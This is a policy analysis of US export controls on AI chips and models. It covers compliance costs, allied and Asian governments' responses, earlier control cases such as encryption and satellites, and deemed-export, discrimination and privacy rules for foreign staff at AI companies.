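The rules appear to impose almost no burden when judged by the official estimate of paperwork. BIS expected its H200 policy to add about 100 applications a year, which at about half an hour each would take the whole industry about 50 hours.

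To comply with export controls, a seller must find out who owns its customer, learn who will use the chips, and keep records in case BIS later asks for them. For an H200 bound for China, it must also pay for laboratory testing and check the buyer's security. A large company can spread the cost of an export department over billions of dollars in sales, while a small company needs much of the same expertise to make only a few sales.

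Waiting for a license also costs sellers money. If a seller borrows $100 million at 8 percent to build servers before it has a license, a wait of 62 days, the official average, adds about $1.4 million in interest. A wait of 180 days adds about $3.9 million. The larger danger is that the customer gives up or a newer chip comes out while the servers are in a warehouse.

Companies also turn away business that the law allows. A fine like the $252 million one Applied Materials faced in February 2026 can outweigh the profit on many small orders, so a cautious seller may refuse any customer it does not fully understand. That would explain why the suppliers in the New York Fed study dropped Chinese customers who were not on any list. Clearer rules could recover some of those sales without supplying restricted companies.

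Some compliance spending creates jobs for American lawyers and export specialists. But those jobs do not produce better chips, and a company might have preferred to hire engineers.

### Which jobs are at stake

A single total for the chip industry hides large differences between kinds of work.

| Jobs | How the controls could reduce them | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Less revenue to pay engineers | No visible cuts to research at Nvidia or AMD; measured losses of staff among earlier suppliers to restricted Chinese companies |
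| Chip manufacturing | Fewer orders for American factories | Little effect from AI chip controls so far, because factories in Taiwan make most of these chips |
| Chipmaking tools | Lost orders from Chinese factories | The most plausible losses, but other causes overlap with them |
| Cloud services | Fewer Chinese customers and delayed sites abroad | Halted shipments and loans since November 2026; no reliable count of jobs |
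| AI development | Sudden loss of the right to sell a model | One 18-day interruption, with no job losses traced to it |

Economists have trouble going further because the controls apply to so few products. To estimate an effect, they need to compare an affected company with a similar one that the controls did not affect. They can compare dozens of electronics suppliers with their competitors, but no other company is similar enough to Nvidia.

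The projections also leave out jobs that the controls may move to the United States. If an American cloud company buys a server that would otherwise have gone to Shanghai, the company needs a building, electricity and people to run the site. Most of that work is in construction, and a data center employs few people once it is built. Electricians in Texas may therefore gain work from the same rule that eliminates engineering jobs at a toolmaker in California.

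## Whether buyers abroad turn to other suppliers

Losing a sale harms an American company for longer if the buyer finds another supplier and stays with it. The export control also does less for American security, because the buyer still gets much of what the government wanted to deny. Export lawyers call this problem foreign availability. Under the EAR, an item has foreign availability if a country can actually get it from a non-American source in comparable quality and in large enough quantities to make the control ineffective.

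Suppose a buyer wants 1,000 American chips at $10,000 each, and a foreign rival sells a chip that does 60 percent as much work for the same price. If the US government blocks the sale and the buyer takes 1,000 of the rival's chips, the American seller loses the whole $10 million sale, but the buyer still gets 60 percent of the computing power it wanted. If the rival can supply only 100 chips, the seller loses the same amount but the buyer gets only 6 percent, so the control achieves far more.

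William Reinsch, a former export control official, thinks buyers will accept inferior substitutes because they are "better than nothing". His examples in a CSIS column include encryption, commercial satellites and high-performance computers, but the three turned out quite differently.

### Encryption software in the 1990s

Encryption software scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until late 1996 the State Department controlled this software as a munition. Companies could easily export mass-market programs only if the keys were no longer than 40 bits, which allows about a trillion possible keys. Americans could use stronger versions at home. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours.

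Foreign banks had good reason to turn to other suppliers, because some of their customers used American browsers with weak encryption. The German company Brokat sold the banks an add-on that gave these customers 128-bit protection. Two programmers in Australia wrote a free encryption library, SSLeay, which later became the widely used OpenSSL. In *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999) counted 805 foreign products from 35 countries, up from 656 eighteen months earlier. At least 167 of the 805 had strong encryption.

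A count of products does not measure sales, and some of the researchers worked for Network Associates, an American seller of encryption software that stood to gain from looser rules. Nobody has reliable figures over time for the American share of this market. Estimates of lost revenue also varied widely. The Computer Systems Policy Project, a group of computer company executives, warned that American companies could lose as much as $60 billion by 2000. The National Research Council (1996), in *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*, valued the affected market at no less than a few hundred million dollars a year and growing, but stressed that the cost was hard to estimate.

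When the government let companies export most retail encryption in January 2000, American firms still dominated browsers and operating systems. Foreign rivals had mostly filled a gap that the rules had created, and they lost much of their advantage when the rules were relaxed. Brokat became insolvent in 2001, though it had also expanded recklessly during the dot-com boom. Encryption is strong evidence that controls can create substitutes quickly, but weak evidence that the original sellers then lose their market for good.

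### Commercial satellites after 1999

Critics of controls cite satellites more often than any other case. In March 1999 Congress moved commercial communications satellites from the Commerce Department's rules to the State Department's stricter rules for weapons. It acted after investigations into American companies that had helped China understand failed rocket launches. American manufacturers then needed permission even to discuss technical details with customers and insurers in allied countries.

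Alcatel Space, a European company that later became part of Thales Alenia Space, marketed satellites that it said contained no parts subject to the State Department's export rules, so customers could launch them on cheap Chinese rockets. One of them, Chinasat 6B, was launched in 2007. American authorities later found that a US supplier, Aeroflex, had sold controlled electronics for such satellites without the necessary licenses, so the satellites relied more on American technology than their buyers thought.

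According to industry figures, American companies earned roughly 60 percent of global satellite manufacturing revenue before the change and roughly 40 percent in the decade after it. That comparison probably overstates the effect of the rules. In the late 1990s American companies were building Iridium and Globalstar, two networks with dozens of satellites each, and their revenue would have fallen once those networks were complete. Demand for new satellites then collapsed when the telecommunications boom ended. European manufacturers had also been merging into larger firms that could compete for big contracts.

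A CSIS working group (2008) found the large American space companies in reasonable health, partly because they had military customers, and was more worried about the small firms that supplied them with parts. In a survey by the Bureau of Industry and Security (2014), companies estimated that export controls had lost them between about $1 billion and $2 billion in sales from 2009 to 2012. Companies may have blamed the State Department's rules for some contracts they lost on price. Congress allowed most commercial satellites to return to the Commerce Department's rules from 2014, but kept the ban on exports to China.

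American companies probably lost orders from allies because of the controls, since satellite operators could choose a European manufacturer each time they replaced a satellite. How much of the 20-percentage-point fall the controls caused is unknown.

### High-performance computers

In the 1990s the US government limited exports of fast computers based on their speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). From 1995, civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia could buy computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a license. By January 2002 the limit was 190,000 MTOPS, about 27 times as high.

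The government based its 1995 decision largely on a study by Seymour Goodman and colleagues at Stanford, who argued that machines up to about that speed would soon be too widely available to control. *Information on the Decision to Revise High Performance Computer Controls* (GAO, 1998) challenged the evidence. GAO found that American companies and their subsidiaries dominated the market abroad, and that their only large competitors were from Japan, which had similar export controls.

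Export controls on supercomputers encouraged some countries to build their own. After the United States refused to sell India the Cray supercomputer it wanted in the 1980s, India founded a national computing center, which finished its first supercomputer in 1991. But around 2000, American companies still built the large majority of the world's 500 fastest computers.

Foreign buyers could also get around the controls by connecting many ordinary computers, each below the limit, into a cluster that did the work of a supercomputer. In December 2000 GAO called the control system ineffective, largely for this reason. The computers in these clusters were often American too, so the controls lost much of their value to national security, but American companies lost little of their market.

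In 2015 the United States stopped Intel from supplying processors for an upgrade of China's Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest computer. A year later, a new Chinese machine built with Chinese processors replaced Tianhe-2 as the fastest. Chinese engineers had been developing those processors for about a decade, so the ban did not start their work, though it may have given them more money and urgency.

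### What allies did after the June order

European politicians reacted to the June 2026 order against Anthropic within hours, and most called for independence from American technology. Jordan Bardella, a leader of the French far right, urged support for the French AI developer Mistral. Bruno Retailleau, a conservative candidate for president, warned that a nation relying on others for technology could be "unplugged overnight". In *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, Bracy quotes the British MP Al Carns, a former armed forces minister, complaining that British hospitals had been testing a model that "got switched off by a foreign government".

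Canada had more at stake than most countries because Anthropic had given the Canadian government access to Mythos earlier that month. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the order a "massive wake-up call" (Rieger, 2026, *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models puts control over AI*). Cohere competes with Anthropic for business customers, so Gomez would benefit if the order led them to look for other suppliers.

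Spending plans are better evidence than speeches, but the main ones came before the order, so they can't be responses to it. The European Commission had proposed a package to strengthen the European Union's own chips, AI, cloud services and open-source software. Canada published a national AI strategy in the week of the order, promising more choice of AI tools and new alliances with like-minded countries. The order may have made both plans easier to fund, because finance ministers had now seen what losing access looks like.

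Reports of customers leaving have the same timing problem. Bracy cites an investigation by the magazine Wired that found dozens of European governments, companies and other organizations moving away from large American technology companies or planning to. Many had worried about a "kill switch" for years. In 2025 the International Criminal Court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German product after the United States sanctioned its prosecutor.

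The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that measures like the June order should not discriminate against partners, but Washington gave allies no exemption.

Some advisers recommended milder precautions. Brian Hengesbaugh, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, told companies to plan for losing access to an AI model. A company can do this by testing a second model and keeping a contract for it. The first supplier then loses little revenue while its model remains available, but the customer can switch almost immediately if access ends.

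### Whether the order proved American AI unreliable

Elly Rostoum, a fellow at the think tank CEPA, argues that allied governments learned from the order that if they build their operations on American AI, they depend on a supplier that Washington can cut off unilaterally, immediately and without meaningful appeal. She thinks they will remember this even though the order lasted only 18 days. She also expects Chinese models with fewer safeguards to match Fable 5 within months, and American export controls cannot restrict those models.

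In *The Anthropic episode*, Théodore Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, disputes the idea that the United States aimed the order at its allies. He notes that officials reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model for everyone, including Americans, but no law gave them a quick way to order that. Emergency economic powers require a threat that comes largely from abroad, and the Defense Production Act is mainly for directing production. Export controls were available immediately, but they apply to foreign persons, so the order did too. Christakis compares this with the encryption controls of the 1990s, which also did not restrict domestic use.

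He does not defend the order. Nationality was a poor test of who was dangerous, since the order covered a French engineer protecting a hospital but not an American cybercriminal. Allies received no notice. He accepts that Europe's dependence is real, and objects only to citing the episode as proof of American hostility.

The disagreement affects which backup supplier a foreign customer needs. If Christakis is right, the main danger is that officials become alarmed about a particular model, and a German bank can protect itself by keeping a second American supplier, since OpenAI's existing models remained available throughout June. If Washington might cut off Germany, a second American supplier would not help, and the bank needs a European or Chinese one.

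Christakis's account fits the first days better, because the shutdown affected Americans as much as anyone else. It fits the partial release less well, because American organizations got Mythos 5 back before allied governments did. That gap lasted four days and may only have reflected which organizations officials knew best. But OpenAI also limited the release of its next model that month at the White House's request, so buyers abroad get less protection from having two American suppliers than they might expect.

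### The five countries named in November

Five countries came under the new chip license requirement in November 2026. In the first weeks, their governments mostly tried to keep their access to American chips, and none announced a switch to Chinese ones.

Singapore offered to help American officials check how companies there use AI chips, as it did at Megaspeed in June 2025. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said his country does not enforce other countries' export controls but will act against businesses that use Singapore to evade them. On November 17 the two governments agreed to work out arrangements for "continued trusted access" to American technology, according to *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026).

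Malaysia has more to lose, having attracted nearly $100 billion of investment in data centers since 2021. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that the country's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators to comply. His ministry planned to notify 117 approved projects once Washington had officially communicated its requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). By December 1 he was complaining that Malaysia could not enforce the rules because it did not know who was importing the chips, and he asked the US for the importers' names, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026).

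On the same day, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim set a limit to this cooperation. He told parliament that Malaysia would accept a condition that American companies export the chips they make there only to the United States. It would not accept a ban on Chinese or other foreign companies investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). His remarks concerned chips leaving Malaysian factories, while the November license requirement mainly concerns chips entering data centers. The remarks still suggest that Malaysia wants American suppliers without giving up Chinese ones.

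Malaysia has already found it difficult to choose Huawei. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced a national AI system that would run on Huawei's Ascend chips, with 3,000 in use by 2026, then withdrew the remarks a day later. The U.S. Bureau of Industry and Security had just warned that using Ascend chips could break American law. This legal risk can deter buyers abroad from using chips that Huawei offers for sale.

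Thai officials were calmer. Bangkokbiznews' *‘BOI’ มั่นใจสหรัฐคุมส่งออกชิปไม่กระทบไทย ชี้อนุมัติโครงการคุณภาพ* (2026) reports that the country's investment board expected no effect because its main digital investors are American companies. The central bank expected a limited impact, according to Thailand Business News' *Bank of Thailand Sees Limited Impact from US AI Chip Curbs* (2026). Bangkokbiznews also reports that the commerce ministry put the American share of Thailand's chip imports at only 0.7 percent, but still asked Washington to clarify the criteria and exemptions. That percentage is not very reassuring, since the license requirement also covers Nvidia chips that arrive from Taiwan.

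Indonesia's digital minister, Meutya Hafid, said her government had prepared three measures in response to US export controls on AI chips (Antara News, *Indonesia prepares 3 measures to address US AI chip export controls*, 2026). Four days later, the United States said it was ready to build a secure framework for AI exports to Indonesia (Antara News, *US ready to build secure AI export framework with Indonesia*, 2026). Brazil's government is still assessing the effects (Jornal de Brasília, *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips*, 2026). The rule could delay a federal supercomputer there. It could also slow private data centers that the government is encouraging through an incentive program called Redata (Queiroz, *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil por suspeita de desvio*, 2026).

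When BIS announced the rule, it said the United States still wanted the world to adopt its technology "for legitimate commercial purposes". The license requirement may push some customers toward American companies. The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) warns that the exemption for American-owned data centers could give American cloud companies an advantage in Thailand. Local data center operators have more reason to consider Huawei.

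### Signs of switching

Chinese models were gaining foreign users well before June 2026. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) found that Chinese developers accounted for about 17 percent of Hugging Face downloads over the most recent year in their data, and American developers for about 16 percent. Downloads exaggerate use because automated systems fetch the same files repeatedly and many developers try a model without adopting it. They can also understate use, since one download can serve a whole company.

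OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models, records which models they use. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) found that Chinese open-weight models handled about 13 percent of its traffic on average over a year. Their share rose from as low as 1.2 percent in late 2024 to nearly 30 percent in some weeks. OpenRouter's customers are mostly independent developers and small companies, who switch more readily than a ministry or a bank. The figures also measure text rather than spending, and Chinese models are cheap, so their share of spending is probably smaller.

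At least one public body has switched. In November 2025 AI Singapore, a government-funded program, chose Alibaba's Qwen as the basis for a new version of its Southeast Asian language model. It had built earlier versions on models from Meta and Google.

Price and openness explain this growth better than fear of export controls. American companies, which have no reason to fear losing access through an export ban, are also using more Chinese open models because they cost less and perform almost as well, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*. The June order may have added to the growth abroad, since nobody can withdraw a model that a customer has already downloaded. To separate that effect from price, researchers would need to find that foreign use grew faster than American use after June.

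The US government could also widen the gap between American and foreign buyers by restricting Chinese models at home. Axios reports that the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI developers on the Entity List in 2025. Other officials stopped that plan, but support for some kind of ban revived in the summer of 2026. A ban would protect American developers from Chinese competition at home, but it would not make their models cheaper for buyers abroad.

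A fall in foreign revenue would be the clearest sign that customers had left. Anthropic's October filing cannot show whether revenue fell after the order, because its figures end on June 30, the day Commerce lifted it. Nvidia's sales doubled in the year to October 2026, so buyers were not abandoning American chips in large numbers, but those figures predate the November rule.

Even complete figures could be misread. Singapore accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's global chip revenue in 2025, but customers there used only 1 percent of the chips, Tham reports. The rest were billed to Singapore and went elsewhere. If Nvidia's Singapore revenue falls in 2027, the reason may be that some companies changed their billing address rather than switched suppliers.

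The June order was also a poor test of whether buyers abroad would switch suppliers. Hardly any customers had come to depend on such a new model, and those that lost access in June had it back by July.

### How AI differs from the older cases

The older controls each covered one kind of product. A buyer of AI needs both a model and the chips to run it, and replacing a model is very different from replacing chips.

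| Product | Cost of switching | Time needed to switch | Suppliers outside the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption software | Low for a new purchase, higher once built into a bank's systems | Weeks to months | Hundreds |
| Communications satellites | Low for the next satellite, prohibitive for one in orbit | Years, since each satellite takes two or three to build | A handful, mainly European |
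| High-performance computers | High, because users must adapt their programs | Months to years | A few Japanese companies, plus clusters of ordinary machines |
| AI chips | High, because most software is written for Nvidia | Months to years, and longer if the rival is short of supply | Few, with Huawei the most prominent |
| AI models | Low for simple uses, higher for complex agents | Hours to months | Several Chinese developers, Mistral, Cohere and others |

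AI models resemble encryption software in that customers can sometimes switch suppliers easily. Many providers accept requests in the same format, so a programmer may need to edit only a few lines. The company then has to check that the new model gives acceptable answers, which takes longer if the model controls other software or handles sensitive decisions. Judging by encryption, some customers would probably come back if access became reliable again. But AI models improve every few months, so a rival that gains users, revenue and feedback during a ban could be much stronger when the ban ends.

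Chips are closer to satellites, but foreign buyers have fewer alternatives. In 1999 an operator that wanted to avoid American paperwork could order an equally good satellite from France, but a data center in Johor can't get an equally good AI chip from Huawei. Huawei makes a small fraction of the number Nvidia does and sells most of them to Chinese customers, so its chips would at present fail the EAR's test on both quality and quantity. Controls on chips therefore have much more time to work before American companies lose customers abroad than controls on access to models do.

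A foreign company that switches from Claude to a Chinese open model will probably still run the new model on Nvidia chips, in its own data center or a rented one, so Nvidia may keep a customer that Anthropic loses.

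## How export law treats foreign staff at AI companies

Export controls also apply inside an AI company's offices, because the deemed-export rule covers what the company shows its foreign staff. Chipmakers, defense contractors and universities have worked under this rule for decades. It fits AI companies less well, because it doesn't cover some of their most valuable secrets but does cover certain answers their models can write.

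### What counts as a release

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), defines what counts as releasing technology. A company releases technology when a foreign person inspects something that reveals it, or when people exchange it in speech or writing. Reviewing controlled source code on a shared screen counts, and so does explaining a controlled design at a whiteboard. Using a password or decryption key to open such material requires the same permission as handing it over. The rule covers releases "to yourself or another person", so a foreign engineer who opens controlled material without permission can violate it even if no one else is involved.

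The information must also be of a kind that needs a license. The EAR do not cover published information or the results of fundamental research, which is research that scientists intend to publish freely. Colleagues of any nationality can therefore discuss a published paper on training models. Unpublished training methods are subject to the EAR but do not necessarily need a license. Anything that is subject to the EAR but not on the Commerce Control List is classified as EAR99, and a company can usually share EAR99 technology with a foreign employee without a license. Model weights are probably EAR99 too, now that BIS has deleted the entry for them.

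In *Foreign Talent, Domestic Risk*, an alert from the law firm Buchalter, Upadhyay (2026) warns employers that AI model design and certain training parameters may require authorization. She wrote in February, when the regulations still had an entry for model weights. By December, companies had less reason to worry about the model itself and more about related items, such as designs for advanced chips, some security software and controlled information in a model's answers.

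Training a model on Nvidia's chips does not give an engineer the technology for making them. Some entries also control technology for the "use" of an item. Faegre Drinker's *Deemed Exports and Hiring of Foreign Nationals* (2021) explains that BIS has in the past required such information to cover operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing, so an ordinary operating manual, which does not cover all six, would not have qualified.

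### Citizenship, residence and license exceptions

The deemed export rule goes by a foreign person's latest citizenship or permanent residence, so a Chinese citizen who becomes a permanent resident of Canada counts as Canadian even if she keeps her Chinese passport. If a person's status is unclear, the Bureau of Industry and Security weighs family, professional, financial and employment ties, according to its *Deemed exports*.

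An employer can quickly check a worker's citizenship and immigration status, but these are a poor guide to whom it can trust. Two engineers may have grown up in the same Chinese city, where their parents still live. If one has a green card and the other has a work visa, the employer may need an export license only for the one with the visa.

The foreign person's country determines whether the company needs a license for a particular technology and whether an exception is available. Two exceptions matter most for staff:

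- **Technology and Software under Restriction (TSR)** covers technology that BIS controls only for national security reasons. It is open to nationals of a large group of countries that leaves out China and Russia. The employee must promise in writing not to pass the technology to nationals of restricted countries.
- **Strategic Trade Authorization (STA)** covers more kinds of technology, but only for nationals of a smaller group of partners, including Germany, Japan and India. It also requires a signed statement.

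Canadians seldom need either exception, because most EAR license requirements do not apply to Canada. Neither exception covers Chinese nationals, so an employer usually needs an individual license to give them controlled technology.

Each application covers one person and includes a resume, which officials use to judge the risk that the technology will be passed on. They can approve the application on condition that the employer follows certain safeguards. Until the license arrives, the employer must keep the employee away from the controlled work. Even the official average wait of about two months is long for a new hire in a field where a model can lead the rankings for only a few months.

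BIS has not always extended new controls to foreign staff. Its October 2022 AI chip rules left deemed exports out of the new license requirement for advanced chips and related technology, though older controls on semiconductor technology still applied to foreign engineers. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* describes the Diffusion Rule's exemption for regular employees. The exemption depended on where the employer was based, so even a Chinese national at an American company could have qualified.

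### Military technical data

The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover weapons and the technical data for making and using them. These rules are stricter because they can require permission for a foreign person from any country, including Canada, and because they take more of a person's history into account. Boston College's *Key Definitions* explains that releasing technical data to a foreign person under the ITAR is an export to every country where the person holds or has ever held citizenship, and to any country where the person is a permanent resident.

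The Commerce Department treats a former Chinese citizen who is now Canadian as Canadian, while the State Department treats the same person as both Canadian and Chinese. This difference can determine whether a license is granted, because the State Department has a policy of refusing licenses for Chinese nationals.

Upadhyay puts the maximum civil fine at about $374,000 per violation under the EAR, or more for large transactions, and at over $1.2 million under the ITAR. Willful violations can lead to 20 years in prison. Boeing agreed to pay $51 million over ITAR violations that included unauthorized transfers of technical data to foreign persons. Her other examples, Seagate and Cadence, paid much more, but their cases concerned sales to restricted customers abroad, not access by employees.

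### The certificate on a visa petition

An employer has to consider these rules before a foreign engineer starts work. To sponsor an H-1B visa, the main American visa for skilled workers, it files Form I-129, where it must certify either that it needs no license to release technology to the worker, or that it needs one and will withhold the technology until it has permission. The same requirement applies to L-1 visas for transfers within a company and O-1A visas for people of extraordinary ability.

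The certificate works reasonably well for a chip designer, whose employer can classify the designs in advance, but less well for an engineer at an AI company, who may later test a model that did not exist when the company filed the petition. An employer could also have truthfully certified in May 2026 that it needed no license for an engineer, and then needed one on June 12 because of a letter about a single model.

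### Three employees and three kinds of access

Suppose an AI company employs a Canadian on a work visa who has never held another nationality, a Chinese national on a work visa, and a Chinese-born permanent resident of the United States. Each might use the company's public model, use a more capable unreleased model, or handle a model's weights. The table shows whether the company would need a Commerce Department license in each case.

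| Kind of access | Canadian on a work visa | Chinese national on a work visa | Chinese-born permanent resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public model, ordinary rules | No | No | No |
| Unreleased model, ordinary rules | No, with rare exceptions for controlled answers | Not for access, but yes for most controlled answers | No |
| Weights, ordinary rules | No | No | No |
| Any of the three, if an order like that of June 2026 names the model | Yes | Yes | No |

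The first row follows from BIS's old position that using software over a network is not an export. Commerce disregarded that position in June. A public model could also generate export-controlled information, but its safeguards should block most requests for dangerous information.

An unreleased model is riskier than a released one because it is usually more capable and has fewer safeguards. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a July 2026 article by Khawam and Schnabel, gives the example of testing before release. To find out whether a model can help someone make a chemical weapon, an employee has to ask it, and a good answer may be controlled technology. If it is, an employee who is a Chinese national would need a license to run that test, but not to ask the same model to fix a spreadsheet.

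The same test could also produce military technical data, and the company may not know which rules apply until it has read the test's output. The Canadian would need the State Department's permission to receive such data, and the Chinese national would almost certainly be denied such permission. The permanent resident could run the test freely, because she is not a foreign person under either set of rules.

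As of December 2026, ordinary export rules do not require a company to get a license before a foreign employee handles model weights, even though the weights may be its most valuable secret. The source code that an engineer uses alongside the weights may still be controlled, and the company cannot ignore evidence that an employee is working for a foreign intelligence service. Otherwise, it has to rely on its own security rules, employment contracts and trade secret law.

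An order like that of June 2026 replaces this analysis with a single test of whether the employee is a foreign person. The Canadian and the Chinese national need the same license for the same model, whatever their task. The order leaves them free to use models it does not name, including the company's older ones.

### Technology control plans and graded vetting

Companies in other industries handle deemed exports through a technology control plan, a written procedure for deciding which staff may access controlled technology, and how. BIS looks for six elements in such a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, staff screening, training, and self-evaluation.

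Khawam and Schnabel argue that every leading AI company whose foreign staff might reach controlled information should log the questions its staff put to internal models and the answers they receive. An aerospace company can log who opened which file, but at an AI company, controlled information may not exist until somebody asks a model for it. The log would help the company find and report violations.

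They would also scale background checks to the harm an employee could do:

| What the employee can reach | Proposed check |
|---|---|
| Neither unreleased models nor weights, as with most staff | Immigration status and a search of government lists of restricted parties |
| Unreleased models, or tests involving cyberattacks and chemical, biological or nuclear weapons | A review of travel, contacts and business ties with certain countries |
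| Raw weights, or controls that can disable a model's safeguards | A stricter review with a detailed questionnaire and continuous monitoring, adapted from the guidelines for security clearances |

The middle level borrows from an ITAR provision under which nationality alone does not bar an employee from defense data. The employer can instead screen employees for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel there, continuing business ties or contact with their agents or nationals. The provision was written for foreign companies that receive American defense data, so an American AI company could copy the screening method but could not rely on the provision for permission to share controlled data with foreign staff.

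Graded vetting has clear advantages over a ban by nationality, because it concentrates on the few people who could do serious damage and can cover Americans who handle the weights as well as foreigners. But judging people by their contacts may depend on nationality more than its supporters hope. Nearly every engineer who grew up in China has parents, friends or former classmates there, and visits them. An employer that counts those ties heavily may exclude most Chinese staff, much as a ban would, while one that disregards them may miss an employee whose family is vulnerable to pressure. The method will work only if reviewers can tell ordinary family ties from signs of government control, and private companies have little of the intelligence needed to do that.

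Vetting does not replace a license either. Khawam and Schnabel expect companies to keep applying for licenses for some Chinese staff and to exclude them from certain tests of models' weapons knowledge. They aim to limit those restrictions to a few jobs, so that a Chinese engineer who is barred from testing a model's knowledge of nerve agents can still work on its ability to write software.

### Discrimination and privacy law

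Federal law usually forbids employers from hiring only American citizens for sensitive jobs, even if they are worried about breaking export rules. The Immigration and Nationality Act bars most employers from preferring citizens over lawful permanent residents, refugees or people with asylum, though it does not protect permanent residents who wait too long to apply for citizenship. Employers may discriminate by citizenship when a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it, but the export rules do not require it because they treat permanent residents and protected refugees like citizens.

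The Justice Department's settlement with General Motors in April 2023 shows the risk of checking too much. The company had combined its export screening with the check that every American employer makes on a new employee's right to work, so it required permanent residents to produce an unexpired foreign passport, which they did not need for either purpose. General Motors paid a civil penalty of $365,000. In the example above, the employer should ask the Chinese-born permanent resident only enough to establish that she is not a foreign person, since her birthplace is irrelevant to the license.

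The Justice Department does not always enforce this law with the same vigor. In August 2023 it sued SpaceX, alleging that the company had wrongly cited export controls as a reason not to hire refugees and people granted asylum. The government dropped the case in February 2025, after the change of administration.

People on work visas have less protection because the ban on citizenship discrimination generally does not cover them, but Title VII of the Civil Rights Act still protects them from discrimination by national origin. An employer can deny a Chinese national access to technology if it lacks the required license. It would have a weaker defense if it rejected every Chinese applicant to avoid the paperwork, including for jobs that involve no controlled technology. Graded vetting raises a similar risk if a company investigates its Chinese-born permanent residents more closely than others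 who do the same work.

State privacy law also makes it harder to vet applicants, mainly in California, where most of the leading AI companies have their headquarters. Under the state's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act, an employer that hires an outside firm to investigate an applicant must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written permission and let the applicant ask for a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these duties can stop companies from checking for foreign influence, because companies don't want to give a counterintelligence assessment to the person it describes.

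Khawam and Schnabel suggest that the government could do the sensitive part of the check, keep the evidence and send the company only a recommendation about access. Congress could also override the state's procedures for a few defined jobs. Either change would make thorough checks easier, but an engineer who lost access might never learn why, so she could not point out that investigators had confused her with someone of the same name. A company would also need to know whether it had to follow the recommendation, because federal discrimination law makes an exception for legal requirements but not for voluntary cooperation.

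### Proposals to restrict foreign staff

The government has considered stricter treatment of foreign staff before. In 2004 the Commerce Department's inspector general criticized the policy of looking only at a person's latest citizenship or permanent residence. In March 2005 BIS asked for comments on using country of birth instead. Under that test, an engineer who left China as a child and became a Canadian citizen would have needed a license as a Chinese national. BIS also suggested controlling "use" technology if the information covered any one of the six activities in the definition of "use", rather than all six.

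Universities and companies objected that the changes would burden ordinary research, where foreign students and staff use controlled equipment every day. BIS withdrew the proposal in May 2006 and kept its existing policy. In late 2007, an advisory committee that BIS had set up to study the problem recommended controlling fewer technologies but looking at more of a person's background, including birthplace, past residence and conduct. The recommended assessment resembles the graded vetting that Khawam and Schnabel now propose, but BIS did not adopt it as its general rule.

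In 2026, The Information's *Anthropic Ban Stirs Concerns at OpenAI and Beyond*, which Khawam and Schnabel cite, reported that administration officials had floated a much broader restriction, barring foreign employees of American AI companies from frontier models. Industry opposition reportedly kept the idea out of the June 2 executive order. The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026), also relying on The Information, reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to staff on the weekend after the order to Anthropic. He said OpenAI had argued forcefully to the government that staying ahead depends on hiring the best people from anywhere.

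It is unclear how close the idea came to becoming policy. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) compares the signed order with a draft from May and finds two notable differences. The signed order gave officials up to 30 days of early access to a model instead of 90, and it added the Commerce Secretary to the consultations. Neither change concerns foreign staff, so officials had probably dropped the idea before the May draft or never included it in any draft.

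The administration signed an executive order without such a ban, but ten days later it imposed one on a single company through its letter to Anthropic. Officials may not have intended the letter as a policy on foreign staff, since their stated concern was the model's safeguards. But the letter showed that they could impose a ban without an executive order.

The government had already promised help with a more selective approach. About a week before the letter, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Agency 120 days to form partnerships with willing companies to protect the most advanced American AI. The help "may include" sharing intelligence about threats, joint security exercises and "assisting with personnel vetting".

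That wording lets the agencies form partnerships without vetting anyone, and lets companies decline. The memorandum also includes no standard for deciding whether an employee is safe and no procedure for an employee to challenge a mistake. Its deadline fell in early October 2026. The memorandum does not require the agencies to publish the arrangements, so outsiders may be unable to tell which companies have received help, or whether any foreign engineer has kept or lost access as a result.

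### Developments since July 2026

Later agreements between the government and AI companies have left the position of foreign staff unclear. The August framework for reviewing advanced models was still secret in mid-October, so a foreign engineer could not check whether it restricted her work. Conner (2026) also asks, in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

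On September 29, six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The government may also let the industry set up a body to write its own safety and security standards (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*). Such a body could adopt common rules on background checks, so that each company would not have to write its own and staff who change employers would face more consistent checks. Companies that agreed on common checks would still have to obey discrimination and privacy law.

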